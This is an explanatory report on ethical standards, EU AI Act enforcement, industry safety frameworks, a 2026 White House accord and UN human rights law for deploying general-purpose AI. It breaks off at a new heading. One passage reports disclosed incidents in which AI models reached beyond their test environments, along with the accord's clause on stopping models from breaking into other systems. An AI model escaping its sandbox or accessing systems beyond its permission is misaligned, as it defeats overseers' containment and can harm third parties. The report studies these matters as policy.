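# Ethical standards and oversight for deploying general-purpose AI in line with human rights: the proposals and whether they can be enforced

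## What is being compared, and what makes a standard enforceable

A general-purpose AI model is one that can do many different tasks and that companies can build into many different products. The models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are the best-known examples. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the field that more than 100 independent experts helped to guide, uses the term for models and systems that "can perform a wide variety of tasks". A model can meet that definition without matching people at all of those tasks.

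Such a model may help an employer decide whom to interview, or a bank decide whom to refuse a loan. Governments, international organisations and the companies themselves have therefore written standards for deployment, which means making a model or system available for real use, either by releasing it or by using it on people. In the UN Human Rights Council's *Artificial intelligence procurement and deployment* (2025), a UN working group on business and human rights put the worldwide count at over 1,000 AI-related standards and over 50 governance initiatives. It is much less clear how many of these standards are enforceable, meaning that they can make a company or a public agency act differently when it would rather not.

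### From the model to the person affected

Many AI systems do one job. Engineers build and test a transcription program to transcribe speech, and its buyers know what it is for. The developer of a general-purpose model, by contrast, may not know that a customer's customer is using it to rank job applicants. The European Union's 2024 AI Act has a separate category for general-purpose models, which excludes narrow programs. *EU AI Act unpacked 27*, by the law firm Freshfields, reports that the European Commission gives transcription and image upscaling as examples of such narrow uses.

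Nor do people usually meet the bare model. The drafters of the AI Act set the notion of a model apart from that of an AI system, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 97* shows. The model is the engine, and a system is a finished product with an engine inside. Several parties can stand between the engine and the person whose life it touches. Take a tool that sorts CVs:

- The provider develops the model and places it on the market under its own name, for money or free of charge.
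- A downstream provider, here a software firm, builds the model into the CV-sorting tool.
- The deployer is the organisation that uses the tool in its own work, here an employer.
- The user is the person at the keyboard, here a recruiter.
- The affected person is the job applicant, who may never touch the tool or learn that it exists.

The European Commission's *Article 3* text of the Act defines the legal terms "provider", "downstream provider" and "deployer"; "user" and "affected person" have their ordinary meanings here. One party can hold several roles. A company that runs a chatbot on its own model provides both the model and the system, and someone who asks that chatbot for advice at home is both the user and the person affected. That person is not a deployer, because the Act excludes personal, non-professional use.

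The more organizations are involved in building and using an AI system, the easier it is for each to pass responsibility to another. The UN Human Rights Council report cites the Spanish football league, which the country's data protection authority fined for allegedly failing to assess the risks before biometric identification systems were installed in stadiums. The league replied that it did not process the biometric data. This dispute arose even though the system had one clear purpose. When an employer uses a hiring tool built on a general-purpose model, the employer can blame the tool, the software firm can blame the model, and the model's provider can say it never intended the model to be used for hiring.

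### The rights most often at stake

Lists of the rights differ. Amnesty International's *Violations in the Shell* (2026), a study of AI that generates text, images and other content, covers privacy, non-discrimination, freedom of expression and freedom of thought. Volker Türk, the UN's human rights chief, named privacy, political participation, free expression and work, according to The Financial Express' *UN rights chief warns over generative AI* (2025). Disputes over deployment turn mostly on these six:

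- Privacy. Developers may train a model on data that includes personal information, an example that the UN human rights office gives in UNRIC's *Protecting human rights in an AI-driven world*.
- Non-discrimination. A lender that scores applicants with a system trained on past decisions may repeat the bias in those decisions.
- Freedom of expression. The UN working group received reports that China uses facial recognition to identify dissenters, among others. People who expect identification have reason to keep quiet.
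- Life and health. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview counts safety components in robot-assisted surgery among high-risk uses; a fault there can injure a patient.
- The rights of the child. Some AI systems can generate sexual abuse material that depicts children. An EU ban on such systems takes effect in December 2026.
- Remedy. This is what a person can obtain after a violation, such as compensation, correction or an end to the practice. An applicant who never learns that software ranked her CV has nothing to challenge.

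Several of these examples involve narrow systems rather than general-purpose models. The same rights apply to both, but it is harder to predict which rights a deployment of a general-purpose model will affect.

### Why human rights law binds states first

International human rights law consists largely of treaties between states. The UN Human Rights Committee, the expert body that monitors the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, explained in *General Comment No. 31* (2004) that the Covenant's duties bind states and "do not, as such, have direct horizontal effect", meaning direct effect between private parties. If a private employer's tool rejects an applicant because of her ethnicity, she cannot rely on the Covenant as a treaty against the employer, still less against the company that trained the model.

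But she may have a complaint against the state. In the committee's reading, a state must protect people from private parties as well as from its own officials, and it can breach the Covenant by failing to take appropriate steps to prevent, punish, investigate or redress harm that private parties cause. The committee mentions discrimination in work and housing. It also holds that victims must have accessible and effective remedies, including an end to any continuing violation and, generally, compensation.

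So the Covenant binds the company only through a law that the state has to make. If the state has made no such law, the applicant can only argue with her government about what it failed to do. When a public agency deploys the model, the Covenant applies directly, because it binds every branch and level of government. Companies have a "responsibility to respect" rights under the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, but the Council of Europe, a European human rights organisation, classes those principles as non-binding.

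### Voluntary standards and binding rules

A voluntary standard is a principle, code or promise that carries no legal penalty for breaking it. Lawyers call such texts soft law. A binding rule is a duty that a court or regulator can impose, with legal consequences for breaking it.

The OECD, an organisation of 38 mostly rich countries, issues both binding and non-binding standards. Its Decisions bind every member that does not abstain. Its Recommendations are non-binding political commitments that governments are expected to do their best to follow. They include the *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the first AI standard agreed between governments.

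The line between soft and hard law is less clear than the labels suggest. Soft law can supply the wording of hard law, as when the AI Act, which EU legislators adopted in June 2024, defined an AI system in almost the same words as the OECD's revised definition of November 2023. A promise can also become binding. If a provider under scrutiny offers to reduce a large-scale risk from one of the most capable models, the European Commission can make that offer binding under Article 93 of the Act. And a binding rule that no one applies may constrain a company less than a promise its customers care about.

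### Five questions to put to any standard

A better measure comes from asking five things:

1. Whom does it bind?
2. What exactly must they do?
3. Who checks, and with what access?
4. What follows a breach?
5. Can an affected person start a case?

Two texts show how the test works. One is the OECD's principle that "AI actors should respect the rule of law, human rights" and democratic values. The other is *Article 101*, which lets the European Commission fine providers of general-purpose models.

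On paper, the OECD principle covers more parties than Article 101. It applies to "AI actors", meaning everyone who plays an active part in the life of an AI system, including the provider, the software firm and the employer in the hiring example. But the OECD only calls on them to follow the principle "according to their respective roles" and doesn't say what each role must do, so each can leave the work to the others. Although Article 101 covers only the model's provider, a company can find out whether it is one.

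The OECD principle fails because it is too vague about what these actors must do. It states that they should adopt safeguards "appropriate to the context and consistent with the state of the art". Suppose the CV tool turns down older applicants somewhat more often than younger ones. The principle doesn't specify how large a difference is too large, who should have looked for it, or whether they should have looked before or after release, so nobody could prove a breach. Adding a regulator or a fine without changing the wording would not fix this, because the regulator would have nothing definite to check.

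Article 101, by contrast, sets specific grounds for a fine. The Commission can fine a provider that infringes the relevant provisions of the Act, gives it misleading information, ignores a measure it has requested or refuses access to the provider's model. The European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) lists the underlying duties, which include keeping technical documentation, informing the businesses that build on the model, having a copyright policy and publishing a summary of the training data.

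Most of these duties have little direct connection to human rights. The AI Act addresses rights mainly through a further duty on providers of the most advanced models, who must assess and reduce systemic risk. The Act defines this as large-scale risk, including harm to fundamental rights (the EU's term for the human rights in its own law). A provider could keep flawless documentation while a hiring tool built on its model discriminates against applicants. The Act is precise partly because it requires things that are easier to verify than respect for rights.

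An OECD committee must report on the Recommendation within five years of its latest revision and at least every ten years after that. The committee reviews how well the Recommendation works as a policy instrument, but the Recommendation gives it no access to any company's model. The European Commission can check providers more directly through its AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models. Under Article 91, the Commission can demand a provider's documents. If those are not enough, or if it suspects a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself under Article 92. It can appoint independent experts for this and request access to the model through APIs, the connections by which outside software queries a model, or to the source code.

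Breaching the OECD principle carries no legal penalty. Under the AI Act, the Commission can fine a provider that breaches the rules on models up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, if it finds intent or negligence and has first heard the company. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine. The Commission can also ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It is not required to use either power.

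Neither text offers much help to the rejected applicant who wants to act herself. The OECD would like AI actors to give people enough information to challenge a harmful output, but it names no body to hear the challenge. The AI Office takes complaints from individuals about some AI systems, but the European Commission's *AI Act complaints tool* page expressly excludes complaints about Articles 53 to 55, which contain the duties of model providers. Only downstream providers have a formal channel for complaints about those duties.

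In the hiring example, the software firm can complain about the model's provider, though at some commercial risk. PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems* reports that the firm must give its name and that the provider, on which it depends, can obtain access to the file. An employee of the provider can report anonymously through a whistleblower tool. The applicant can use neither route. She could take a complaint about the CV tool to a national authority, but Article 101 gives her no compensation even if the Commission fines the model's provider. Such a fine is the AI Act's strongest sanction against model providers, and it falls short of the UN committee's idea of remedy.

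### Four positions on what should do the work

Supporters of voluntary standards argue that companies' own codes and promises can keep pace with the technology and shape conduct before legislators agree on a law. Those who start from international human rights law reply that states have already agreed on the rights, so the task is to apply them to AI rather than write new ethics. Advocates of AI-specific regulation want detailed duties and a public regulator that can inspect and punish, because existing legislation is, in the European Commission's words, "insufficient to address the specific challenges AI systems may bring". A fourth group would rely on courts and the laws against discrimination, privacy violations and negligence that already bind companies. An injured person can often invoke these laws without waiting for a regulator to act.

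## The case for voluntary standards

The main argument for voluntary standards is that they can be adopted faster than laws, though few of their defenders believe they bind companies more tightly. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, the developer of Claude, made the argument about speed in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026), writing that in the several years the US Congress can take to act, AI can grow from "an amusing toy" into something with the abilities of a whole country of geniuses. If companies and governments can agree on a voluntary standard within months, it will at least be in place while the technology is changing.

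The dates support him, at least on how quickly texts can be written. The G7, a group of seven rich democracies, began talks on generative AI at Hiroshima in May 2023 and published a code of conduct for developers that October. The EU took more than three years to write and adopt the AI Act, from April 2021 to June 2024. ChatGPT came out halfway through, and legislators had to add rules for general-purpose models to a proposal that contained none.

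Supporters also point out that developers know what a new model can do before any legislator does, and that governments that would never sign the same treaty will often sign a shared statement of principles. With a voluntary text, everyone can also test a definition or procedure before a legislature makes it law.

The G7, UNESCO and the OECD disagree about what should follow their voluntary standards. The G7 meant its code to serve "while governments develop more enduring and/or detailed governance and regulatory approaches". UNESCO, the UN's organisation for education, science and culture, wrote its text "to guide States in the formulation of their legislation, policies or other instruments". The OECD wanted a standard "sufficiently flexible to stand the test of time", which could work alongside a law or without one.

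The Trump administration mostly wants voluntary standards in place of regulation. David Sacks, who has advised the president on AI, wrote that "unnecessary regulation is the biggest threat to innovation in America", as CGTN (2026) reported. The White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026) reports that Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, rejected global governance of AI outright. The case for voluntary standards can mean that they are the best first step or that they are enough, and evidence for the first claim does not always support the second.

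### What governments have agreed on

The OECD's principle on human rights is one of five for the people and organisations that build or run AI. Under the other four, they should aim for broadly shared benefits, be open about how their systems reach results, keep those systems robust and secure, and be accountable for how the systems work. The OECD also makes five recommendations to governments, on matters such as research funding, skills and international cooperation.

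OECD countries revised their AI Principles in May 2024, eighteen months after ChatGPT's release, which is quick for an intergovernmental body. They added that people should be able to override, repair or safely shut down a system that risks causing undue harm, and that AI actors should address misinformation that AI amplifies, while respecting freedom of expression. The principles also spread quickly. Within weeks of their adoption in 2019, the G20, whose members include China and Russia, endorsed principles drawn from them.

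UNESCO's *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, which all 193 member states adopted in November 2021, goes further on rights. It contains four values and ten principles based on respect for human rights, and policy steps in eleven areas, including health, education and work. It also rules out using AI for social scoring (rating people by their behaviour) and mass surveillance.

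China joined that consensus, yet the UN working group received reports of facial recognition being used against dissenters there. Governments with different political systems did agree, but a government risks little by agreeing to a text that nobody will enforce. The agreement is also incomplete, because the United States was outside UNESCO in 2021. It rejoined in 2023 but has given notice that it will leave again at the end of December 2026.

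UNESCO followed the Recommendation with two tools. Governments use the readiness assessment to find gaps in their laws, institutions, skills and infrastructure. The ethical impact assessment is mainly for public bodies about to buy or build an AI system. Their staff record whom the system could harm, how badly, and what they will do about it. If a public employment service applied it to the CV-sorting tool, staff would at least have to consider whether the tool could harm older applicants. But no outsider could require the service to carry out the assessment or act on its findings.

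The G7's Hiroshima code is addressed directly to companies. Its eleven actions for developers of the most advanced systems include testing for risks before and after release, publishing what a system can and cannot do, sharing information about incidents, marking AI-made content and protecting personal data. Under the code, developers should not release systems that pose substantial risks to human rights. The code also refers them to the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights.

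Since February 2025 the OECD has run a reporting scheme for the code. A company fills in a common questionnaire about how it applies the eleven actions, and the OECD publishes the answers. Twenty organisations took part in the first round. The scheme's weakness is that companies report on themselves, but rivals, journalists and employees can compare the answers, and any false answer is on the public record.

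Wide agreement has sometimes come with softer content. MeriTalk's *US Backs New Delhi AI Pact Emphasizing Innovation, Voluntary Safeguards* (2026) reports that more than 80 countries, including the United States, signed the New Delhi Declaration in February 2026, and that the text stresses "industry-led voluntary measures" and policies that enable innovation. The first declaration in the same series of summits, at Bletchley in Britain in 2023, had 28 signatories and concentrated on safety. Two summits are too few to prove that wider agreement weakens the texts, but the direction is discouraging for anyone who hopes they will become stricter as more governments join.

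### How much the texts have in common

Two surveys tested whether the many ethics documents agree. *The global landscape of AI ethics guidelines* (Jobin, Ienca and Vayena, 2019) collected 84 documents from companies, governments and other bodies and coded the values in each. No value appeared in all 84, but transparency appeared in 73, justice or fairness in 68, responsibility and the avoidance of harm in 60 each, and privacy in 47.

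Fjeld, Achten, Hilligoss and colleagues (2020), in *Principled Artificial Intelligence*, found more agreement among 36 prominent documents. All 36 covered fairness and non-discrimination. Privacy and accountability each appeared in 97%, transparency in 94%, safety and security in 81%, and human control of technology in 69%. These percentages are higher partly because each theme combines several narrower principles, and a document counted if it contained any of them.

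Supporters welcome this because hundreds of people in different institutions, many with no authority over each other, arrived at roughly the same list. Legislators can use that list as a starting point for deciding what a law on AI should cover.

But Jobin and colleagues found that the documents diverged on what their shared principles meant, why they mattered, whom they concerned and how to put them into practice. For the CV tool, fairness could mean picking the same share of older and younger applicants, or being equally accurate for both groups. A tool usually can't meet both definitions when the groups differ in the data. Two software firms could therefore sincerely endorse the same principle and build tools that treat the same applicant differently.

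The sample collected by Jobin and colleagues was also lopsided. More than a third of the documents came from the United States and Britain, and African and South American countries were represented only through international organisations. Fjeld and colleagues found that 64% of their 36 documents mentioned human rights, but only five used international human rights as their overall framework. The other mentions suggest that the documents share some vocabulary more than that they agree on a standard.

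### What companies have promised

In July 2023 seven companies, including Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic, made eight promises to President Biden's White House. Eight more companies joined in September, and Apple became the sixteenth in July 2024, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions* (2024). The companies promised to have people inside and outside the company attack their models to find flaws before release, a practice called red-teaming. They also promised to share information about risks, guard their models against theft, invite outsiders to report weaknesses, develop ways to mark AI-made content, publish their models' limits, research bias and privacy, and build AI to help address society's biggest problems.

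The promises about particular models covered only those more powerful than the best then available. The companies intended to keep all their promises until regulation covered the same issues. In 2024, developers and data providers made a narrower set of promises to curb the use of AI to create sexual abuse images, according to the White House's *Key AI Accomplishments* (2024). These promises at least address a specific harm that victims would recognise.

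At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies made commitments that went beyond lists of good practices. They came from the United States, Canada, Europe, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and China, a geographic range that no binding AI rule has matched. Each agreed to publish, before a summit in Paris the next February, the level of severe risk it would find intolerable and how it would stay below that level. If it could not keep a model's risk below that level, it would not develop or deploy the model.

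The result is the safety framework, a kind of document that Anthropic and OpenAI had already published in 2023. It is an if-then rule with three parts:

1. A capability threshold: the company describes a dangerous ability that a model might acquire.
2. A test: staff or outside experts check each new model for that ability.
3. A consequence: the company commits in advance to what it will do if the model has it.

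OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, revised in April 2025, ties safeguards to what a model can do. One threshold, which OpenAI calls High, is the ability to give a novice meaningful help in making a known biological or chemical weapon. If tests suggest that a model has reached this level, the company may release it only with safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm. At a further level, Critical, the safeguards must be in place while OpenAI is still developing the model.

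This is much more specific than "respect human rights". An engineer can run the test, and an outsider who saw the results could say whether OpenAI had followed its own rule. But OpenAI sets the threshold, runs the test, interprets the result and can rewrite the document. The 2025 version also allows OpenAI to relax its requirements if a rival releases a comparably dangerous system without comparable safeguards, so its restraint can depend on how its least careful rival behaves.

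These frameworks also leave out most of the harms that human rights lawyers worry about. In the April 2025 revision, OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion, the category closest to political rights, and left it to other policies. Google DeepMind, however, added harmful manipulation to its framework that September. Neither document had a threshold for hiring tools that discriminate.

The relevant voluntary standards for the hiring tool are usage policies, the rules that a provider sets for its customers. OpenAI's October 2025 policies forbid customers to automate high-stakes decisions about employment, housing or credit without human review. OpenAI adopted this rule voluntarily, but customers accept it by contract and can lose access to the model for breaking it. However, only OpenAI can impose that sanction, and the job applicant is not a party to the contract. If the software firm ignores the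 policy, she depends on OpenAI, a company she may never have heard of, to notice and choose to act against a paying customer.

A more basic complaint about all these documents is that hardly anyone can use them. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Needs a Ten Commandments* (2026), L. Rafael Reif, a former president of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, objected to pages of terms of service and safety frameworks "probably written by lawyers for lawyers". He would prefer a short code that everyone understands. He is right that the current documents are hard for most readers to use, but a short code can be too vague, as the OECD principle shows.

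### The White House Accord of September 2026

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord is less ambitious than its title suggests. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general, as Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) explain in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*, and the document has one page of commitments and one page of signatures.

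Under the Accord, companies that train and deploy frontier models, the most advanced ones, should have four layers of control. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists them:

- Internal controls track what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and deployment. They cover cyberattacks and biological and chemical threats, and should keep models from breaking into other systems.
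- An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes the problems it finds.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
- An independent committee of the board receives the reports and oversees the repairs.

Mascellino also reports that the companies will meet regularly to work out common safety standards. The signatories will therefore have a large say in how strict the four layers are.

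Human rights do not appear in any of the four layers, either in Mascellino's account or in The News International's *Trump releases AI accord with tech executives, formally introduces 'super intelligence'* (2026). Some of the controls could protect life and health, since a biological attack would threaten both. But neither account mentions discrimination, privacy, free expression or remedy.

The Accord creates no new legal duty. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that Trump called it "morally binding" and suggested that a committee of about ten people would oversee it. The article also quotes a statement that "over time, it may make sense to codify these steps" into law.

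Defenders of the Joint Commitment on Frontier AI make modest claims for it. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, called it "a start and an accord that the whole industry could come to" (The Hitavada, *Tech giants vow to safeguard ‘super intelligence’*, 2026). Londono, writing for the libertarian Cato Institute, judged it in many ways a positive step towards self-regulation, though with questions still open (*The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, 2026).

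The clause on models that break into other systems is probably the best argument for voluntary standards. Mascellino connects it with a series of incidents, disclosed by Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI, in which models reached beyond their test environments. Meta's disclosure came in August, and Anthropic reported a further case in September. Companies signed a promise to control a new kind of failure within weeks of knowing about it, and it is hard to imagine a legislature acting that fast.

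Tom Wheeler, a former head of the US communications regulator, objects in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough* (2026) that the Accord lets companies define the scope and scale of their own oversight. Amodei, who signed it, showed little more confidence on the day, telling reporters that "how we address those risks is still under discussion".

The Accord is at least public, which matters more for a promise than for a law. A regulator can enforce a law that few people have read, but only customers, employees, investors and the press can hold a company to a promise, and they have to know its terms. The administration's other voluntary scheme, a framework for government review of frontier models, was called for in an executive order of June 2, 2026 and was still unpublished in early September. In ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), advocates objected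 to a confidential process and asked Trump on September 9 to publish the framework.

### How promises become law

Voluntary texts have supplied material for binding ones. The EU adopted the OECD's definition of an AI system, and the Council of Europe's 2024 treaty on AI and a Colorado law of the same year use nearly the same words. This helps companies that work in several places, because they can decide once whether a product counts as AI.

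California's 2025 law on frontier models requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. Legislators borrowed this procedure from companies, which had already been writing such frameworks voluntarily for two years. The voluntary stage worked as its supporters say it does, by giving legislators working examples and making it hard for developers to claim that the requirement was impossible.

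Voluntary standards that become binding can also become voluntary again. Biden's 2023 executive order built on the companies' promises. It made part of one promise, to share safety test results with the government, mandatory. Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, as CGTN recounts. The companies' promises remained, but keeping them was left to the companies.

A government can also treat a promise as a reason not to legislate. On the day of the Accord, the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them, according to *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026). Basu (2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. Whether the Accord becomes a draft of a law or a substitute for one depends more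 on politics than on its two-page text.

### What doctors have and AI developers lack

*Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* (2019), by the Oxford philosopher Brent Mittelstadt, makes the best-known argument against relying on principles. AI guidelines had settled on principles much like the classic ones of medical ethics: do good, avoid harm, respect people's autonomy and be just. Mittelstadt argued that these principles are useful in medicine because of the institutions around them, and that AI development lacks four things that medicine has.

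- A common aim. Doctor and patient both want the patient to get well, and the doctor has a duty to put the patient's interests first. A developer has no such duty to the people whom a system affects, and its employer wants a return.
- A professional history. Doctors inherit a long tradition of codes, training and argued cases about what a good doctor does. AI developers come from many disciplines and share no comparable tradition.
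- Tested methods. Medicine has ethics committees, review procedures and clinical guidelines that turn a principle into a decision. In 2019 AI had few equivalents with a record of success.
- Accountability. A doctor who betrays a patient can face a lawsuit or lose the licence to practise. An AI engineer has no licence to lose.

In *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018) gave 63 students and 105 professional developers eleven short scenarios, each with an ethical choice. They told some participants, but not others, to consider the code of ethics of the ACM, the main association of computer scientists. The code made no detectable difference to the choices. This suggests that giving people a list of principles achieves little by itself, though answers to imaginary scenarios are weak evidence about behaviour at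 work, and the study covered individuals rather than company policies.

Mittelstadt proposed licensing developers of high-risk AI and paying more attention to how whole companies behave and less to the conscience of individual engineers. He did not conclude that ethics is useless. Some of what he found missing now partly exists. Safety frameworks are a method for turning concerns into decisions, and the US standards institute, NIST, published a general framework for managing AI risks in 2023. The Accord's auditors and board committees are an attempt at accountability, though nobody can strike a company off a register for failing an audit.

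The missing common aim is harder to supply. Amodei's answer, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), is a "race to the top", in which AI companies compete on safety. If customers prefer the safer model, the commercial motive can partly substitute for the duty that doctors have to their patients. This could well hold for harms to the customer, but it is less plausible for the job applicant, because the employer chooses the tool and the applicant is harmed by its mistakes. In the same essay, Amodei also warns of "a race to the bottom, spurred by commercial incentives", and says that recent progress has convinced him that investing in safety is no longer enough without slowing down.

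### Ethics washing

Mittelstadt doubted that principles would change what companies do. Other critics suspect that principles are effective at keeping regulators away. They call this ethics washing, in which a company adopts the language of ethics to look responsible and make a law seem unnecessary. Ben Wagner (2018), in *Ethics as an Escape from Regulation*, argued that ethics had become an easy alternative to government regulation, and that its vagueness let companies choose the values that suited them. Human rights don't offer that choice, since a company cannot drop non-discrimination because it prefers sustainability.

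The philosopher Thomas Metzinger was one of the 52 experts who wrote the European Commission's ethics guidelines for AI, and he described the process in *Ethics washing made in Europe* (2019). He helped draft a list of "red lines", or uses that Europe should never allow, including lethal autonomous weapons and state scoring of citizens. Other members objected to the term, and the published guidelines used "critical concerns" instead.

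Later events partly support both sides. The AI Act bans social scoring, restoring a red line that the experts had softened in their voluntary guidelines. The ban has applied since February 2025, and violations carry fines. The guidelines did not prevent regulation, and the Act's preamble cites them. But the Act excludes military systems, so it did not restore the red line on autonomous weapons.

In *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing*, Elettra Bietti (2020) accepted much of the charge against companies but also criticized some of the people who make it. She argued that critics who treat all talk of ethics as public relations reject reasoning they need themselves. Judging whether a law is just, or whether a promise covers the right harms, requires moral argument. Her reply defends ethics as a way of thinking, but not any particular company's code.

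Wagner gave a more practical test, a list of conditions that an ethics initiative should meet. They include outside participation, independent oversight, openness about how decisions are made, and a guarantee that ethics will not replace human rights. The Accord does reasonably well on independent oversight, if the auditors turn out to be independent, but poorly on human rights. UNESCO's Recommendation is strong on rights but gives nobody the power to inspect a company.

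There is also some evidence against the suspicion that companies make promises only to avoid laws. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei proposed principles for AI legislation alongside the voluntary steps Anthropic had already taken towards them. A company that cites its promises in support of a law is not using them to escape one, but it may still be using them to influence what the law will require, since its own practices are a convenient starting point for legislators.

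## The case for international human rights law

Supporters of international human rights law argue that governments settled the choice of values decades ago in the human rights treaties, so it should not be left to companies. With the CV-sorting tool, they want to know whether an applicant lost a job because of her age or ethnicity, who had a duty to prevent that, and what redress she can get from them. How the tool's makers define fairness matters much less to them.

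In *AI Governance by Human Rights-Centred Design, Deliberation and Oversight* (2020), Karen Yeung, Andrew Howes and Ganna Pogrebna argued that human rights could supply the agreed content that ethics codes lack, but that someone would still have to build a system to enforce those rights. They wanted developers to design systems around rights from the start, test them against those rights, keep records that an investigator could use as evidence, and answer to an independent regulator with the power to punish.

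In *International Human Rights Law as a Framework for Algorithmic Accountability* (2019), Lorna McGregor, Daragh Murray and Vivian Ng objected that most proposals dealt with only one piece of the problem, such as biased data or secrecy. Human rights law covers a system's whole life, from design to use, and provides a definition of harm that states already share. It can also lead to the conclusion that nobody should use a system for a certain purpose.

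The claim that states already share international human rights law needs some qualification. More than 170 states have joined the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, but its legal force is limited in the two countries that build most of the leading general-purpose models. China signed it in 1998 and has never ratified it. The United States ratified it in 1992 but declared that the rights in it would not take direct effect in American courts.

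Unlike lists of ethical principles, the treaties offer a way to settle conflicts. A government that limits privacy or free expression must show that the restriction has a basis in law, pursues a legitimate aim and goes no further than necessary. In *Glukhin v. Russia* (2023), the European Court of Human Rights applied this test to facial recognition. Nikolay Glukhin had travelled on the Moscow metro with a life-size cardboard figure of a protester. The police traced him, apparently with facial recognition, and arrested him in the metro days later. The court found that Russia had violated his rights to privacy and free expression and awarded him €9,800.

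The European Court of Human Rights ruled for Glukhin without needing a special rule about AI. But Russia had already left the Council of Europe and passed a law against carrying out the court's new judgments. Glukhin still depended on the government that had arrested him to pay his award.

Human rights can also count in favour of deploying AI. Yuval Shany, a law professor who once chaired the UN Human Rights Committee, mostly discusses the gaps in human rights law in *The Need for and Feasibility of an International AI Bill of Human Rights* (2025). But he explains that a patient could claim access to a more accurate AI system under the right to the highest attainable standard of health. A government that refuses to use AI may therefore have to justify that choice too.

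### The UN Guiding Principles, step by step

Companies build and sell most AI, but human rights treaties do not bind them directly. The UN's main answer is the *Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights* (2011), a set of 31 principles in three parts. John Ruggie, a Harvard professor, drew them up over six years, and the Human Rights Council endorsed them that year.

The state's duty to protect people from private parties, which is also in the Covenant, comes first. For the CV tool, this means banning discrimination in hiring, having an agency able to enforce the ban, and taking care over what the government itself buys.

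Companies of every size have a responsibility to respect all internationally recognised human rights, whether or not the state meets its own obligations. A software firm could not excuse a biased tool by pointing out that local law allowed it. The responsibility is not legally binding, however.

The part on remedy covers courts, public complaint bodies and companies' own complaint procedures. A company procedure should be easy to find, predictable and fair, and must not be used to keep people out of court.

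To meet its responsibility, a company carries out human rights due diligence, a continuing process of finding, preventing, tracking and reporting the harm it may do to people's rights. A model provider would go through four stages:

1. Assess the harm. Staff could give the model pairs of CVs that differ only in the applicant's age, and talk to groups that represent older workers.
2. Act on the findings. The provider retrains the model, restricts its use in hiring or warns customers, and gives a named team the authority and budget to see this through.
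3. Track the results. Staff repeat the test, and check complaints to see whether the change helped real applicants.
4. Report. The provider tells the public, and especially the people at risk, what it found and did.

Then it starts again, because models, customers and uses change.

Under the Guiding Principles, a company that cannot address every risk at once should start with those most severe for the people affected, whereas companies normally rank risks by how much they could harm the company. Severity depends on scale (how grave the harm is), scope (how many people it reaches) and whether it can be undone.

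A shop that uses a biased hiring tool might wrongly reject a dozen people, who can apply elsewhere. If thousands of employers use tools built on the same model, the scope is far larger, and the harm to each person may also be graver because she could face the same bias wherever she applies. An AI-made sexual image of a child is among the most severe harms even when there is only one victim, because nobody can remove every copy.

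### When a provider's customer discriminates

What a company should do also depends on whether it causes harm, contributes to it, or has a direct link to it through its products or business partners. The Carter Center's *Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights* reproduces wording under which companies with such a link must try to prevent or reduce the harm "even if they have not contributed to those impacts".

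For a provider whose model marks down older applicants, the three cases could look like this:

| The provider's part | What happened | What the provider should do |
|---|---|---|
| Causes the harm | It uses the model to choose its own staff | Stop, and put the harm right |
| Contributes to it | It promotes the model for ranking applicants, although its own tests found the bias | Stop its part, press the customer to change, and help put the harm right |
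| Has a direct link to it | A customer breaks the provider's rule against hiring decisions without human review, and the provider had no reason to know | Press the customer to change, though it need not compensate the applicant itself |

In the last two cases, the employer causes the harm because it makes the hiring decision. Providers will usually want to argue that they were only linked to the harm, because a provider that contributed to it owes the applicant something.

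In 2017 advice about banks, the UN human rights office described a continuum between contributing to harm and being linked to it, and said that a bank's acts and omissions can change where it falls. By the same reasoning, a provider that keeps selling access to the model after receiving credible complaints about the CV tool would begin to contribute to the harm. How many complaints this would take is unclear. Six years after the UN endorsed the principles, the law firm Debevoise and the consultancy Enodo still saw a need to define these terms, and drafted *Practical Definitions of Cause, Contribute, and Directly Linked* (2017).

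A provider that runs its model on its own computers has more power over customers than most suppliers do, because it can cut off their access. It gives up that power if it publishes the model for anyone to download, and it should consider the model's use in hiring tools before doing so.

Nobody can fine a company for ignoring the Guiding Principles. An applicant could complain to a national contact point, an office that each of about fifty governments runs under the OECD's guidelines for multinational companies. Those guidelines use the same three categories of involvement as the Guiding Principles. The office can mediate and publish its findings, but it can't order the provider to pay or even to take part.

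### What the UN has asked governments to do

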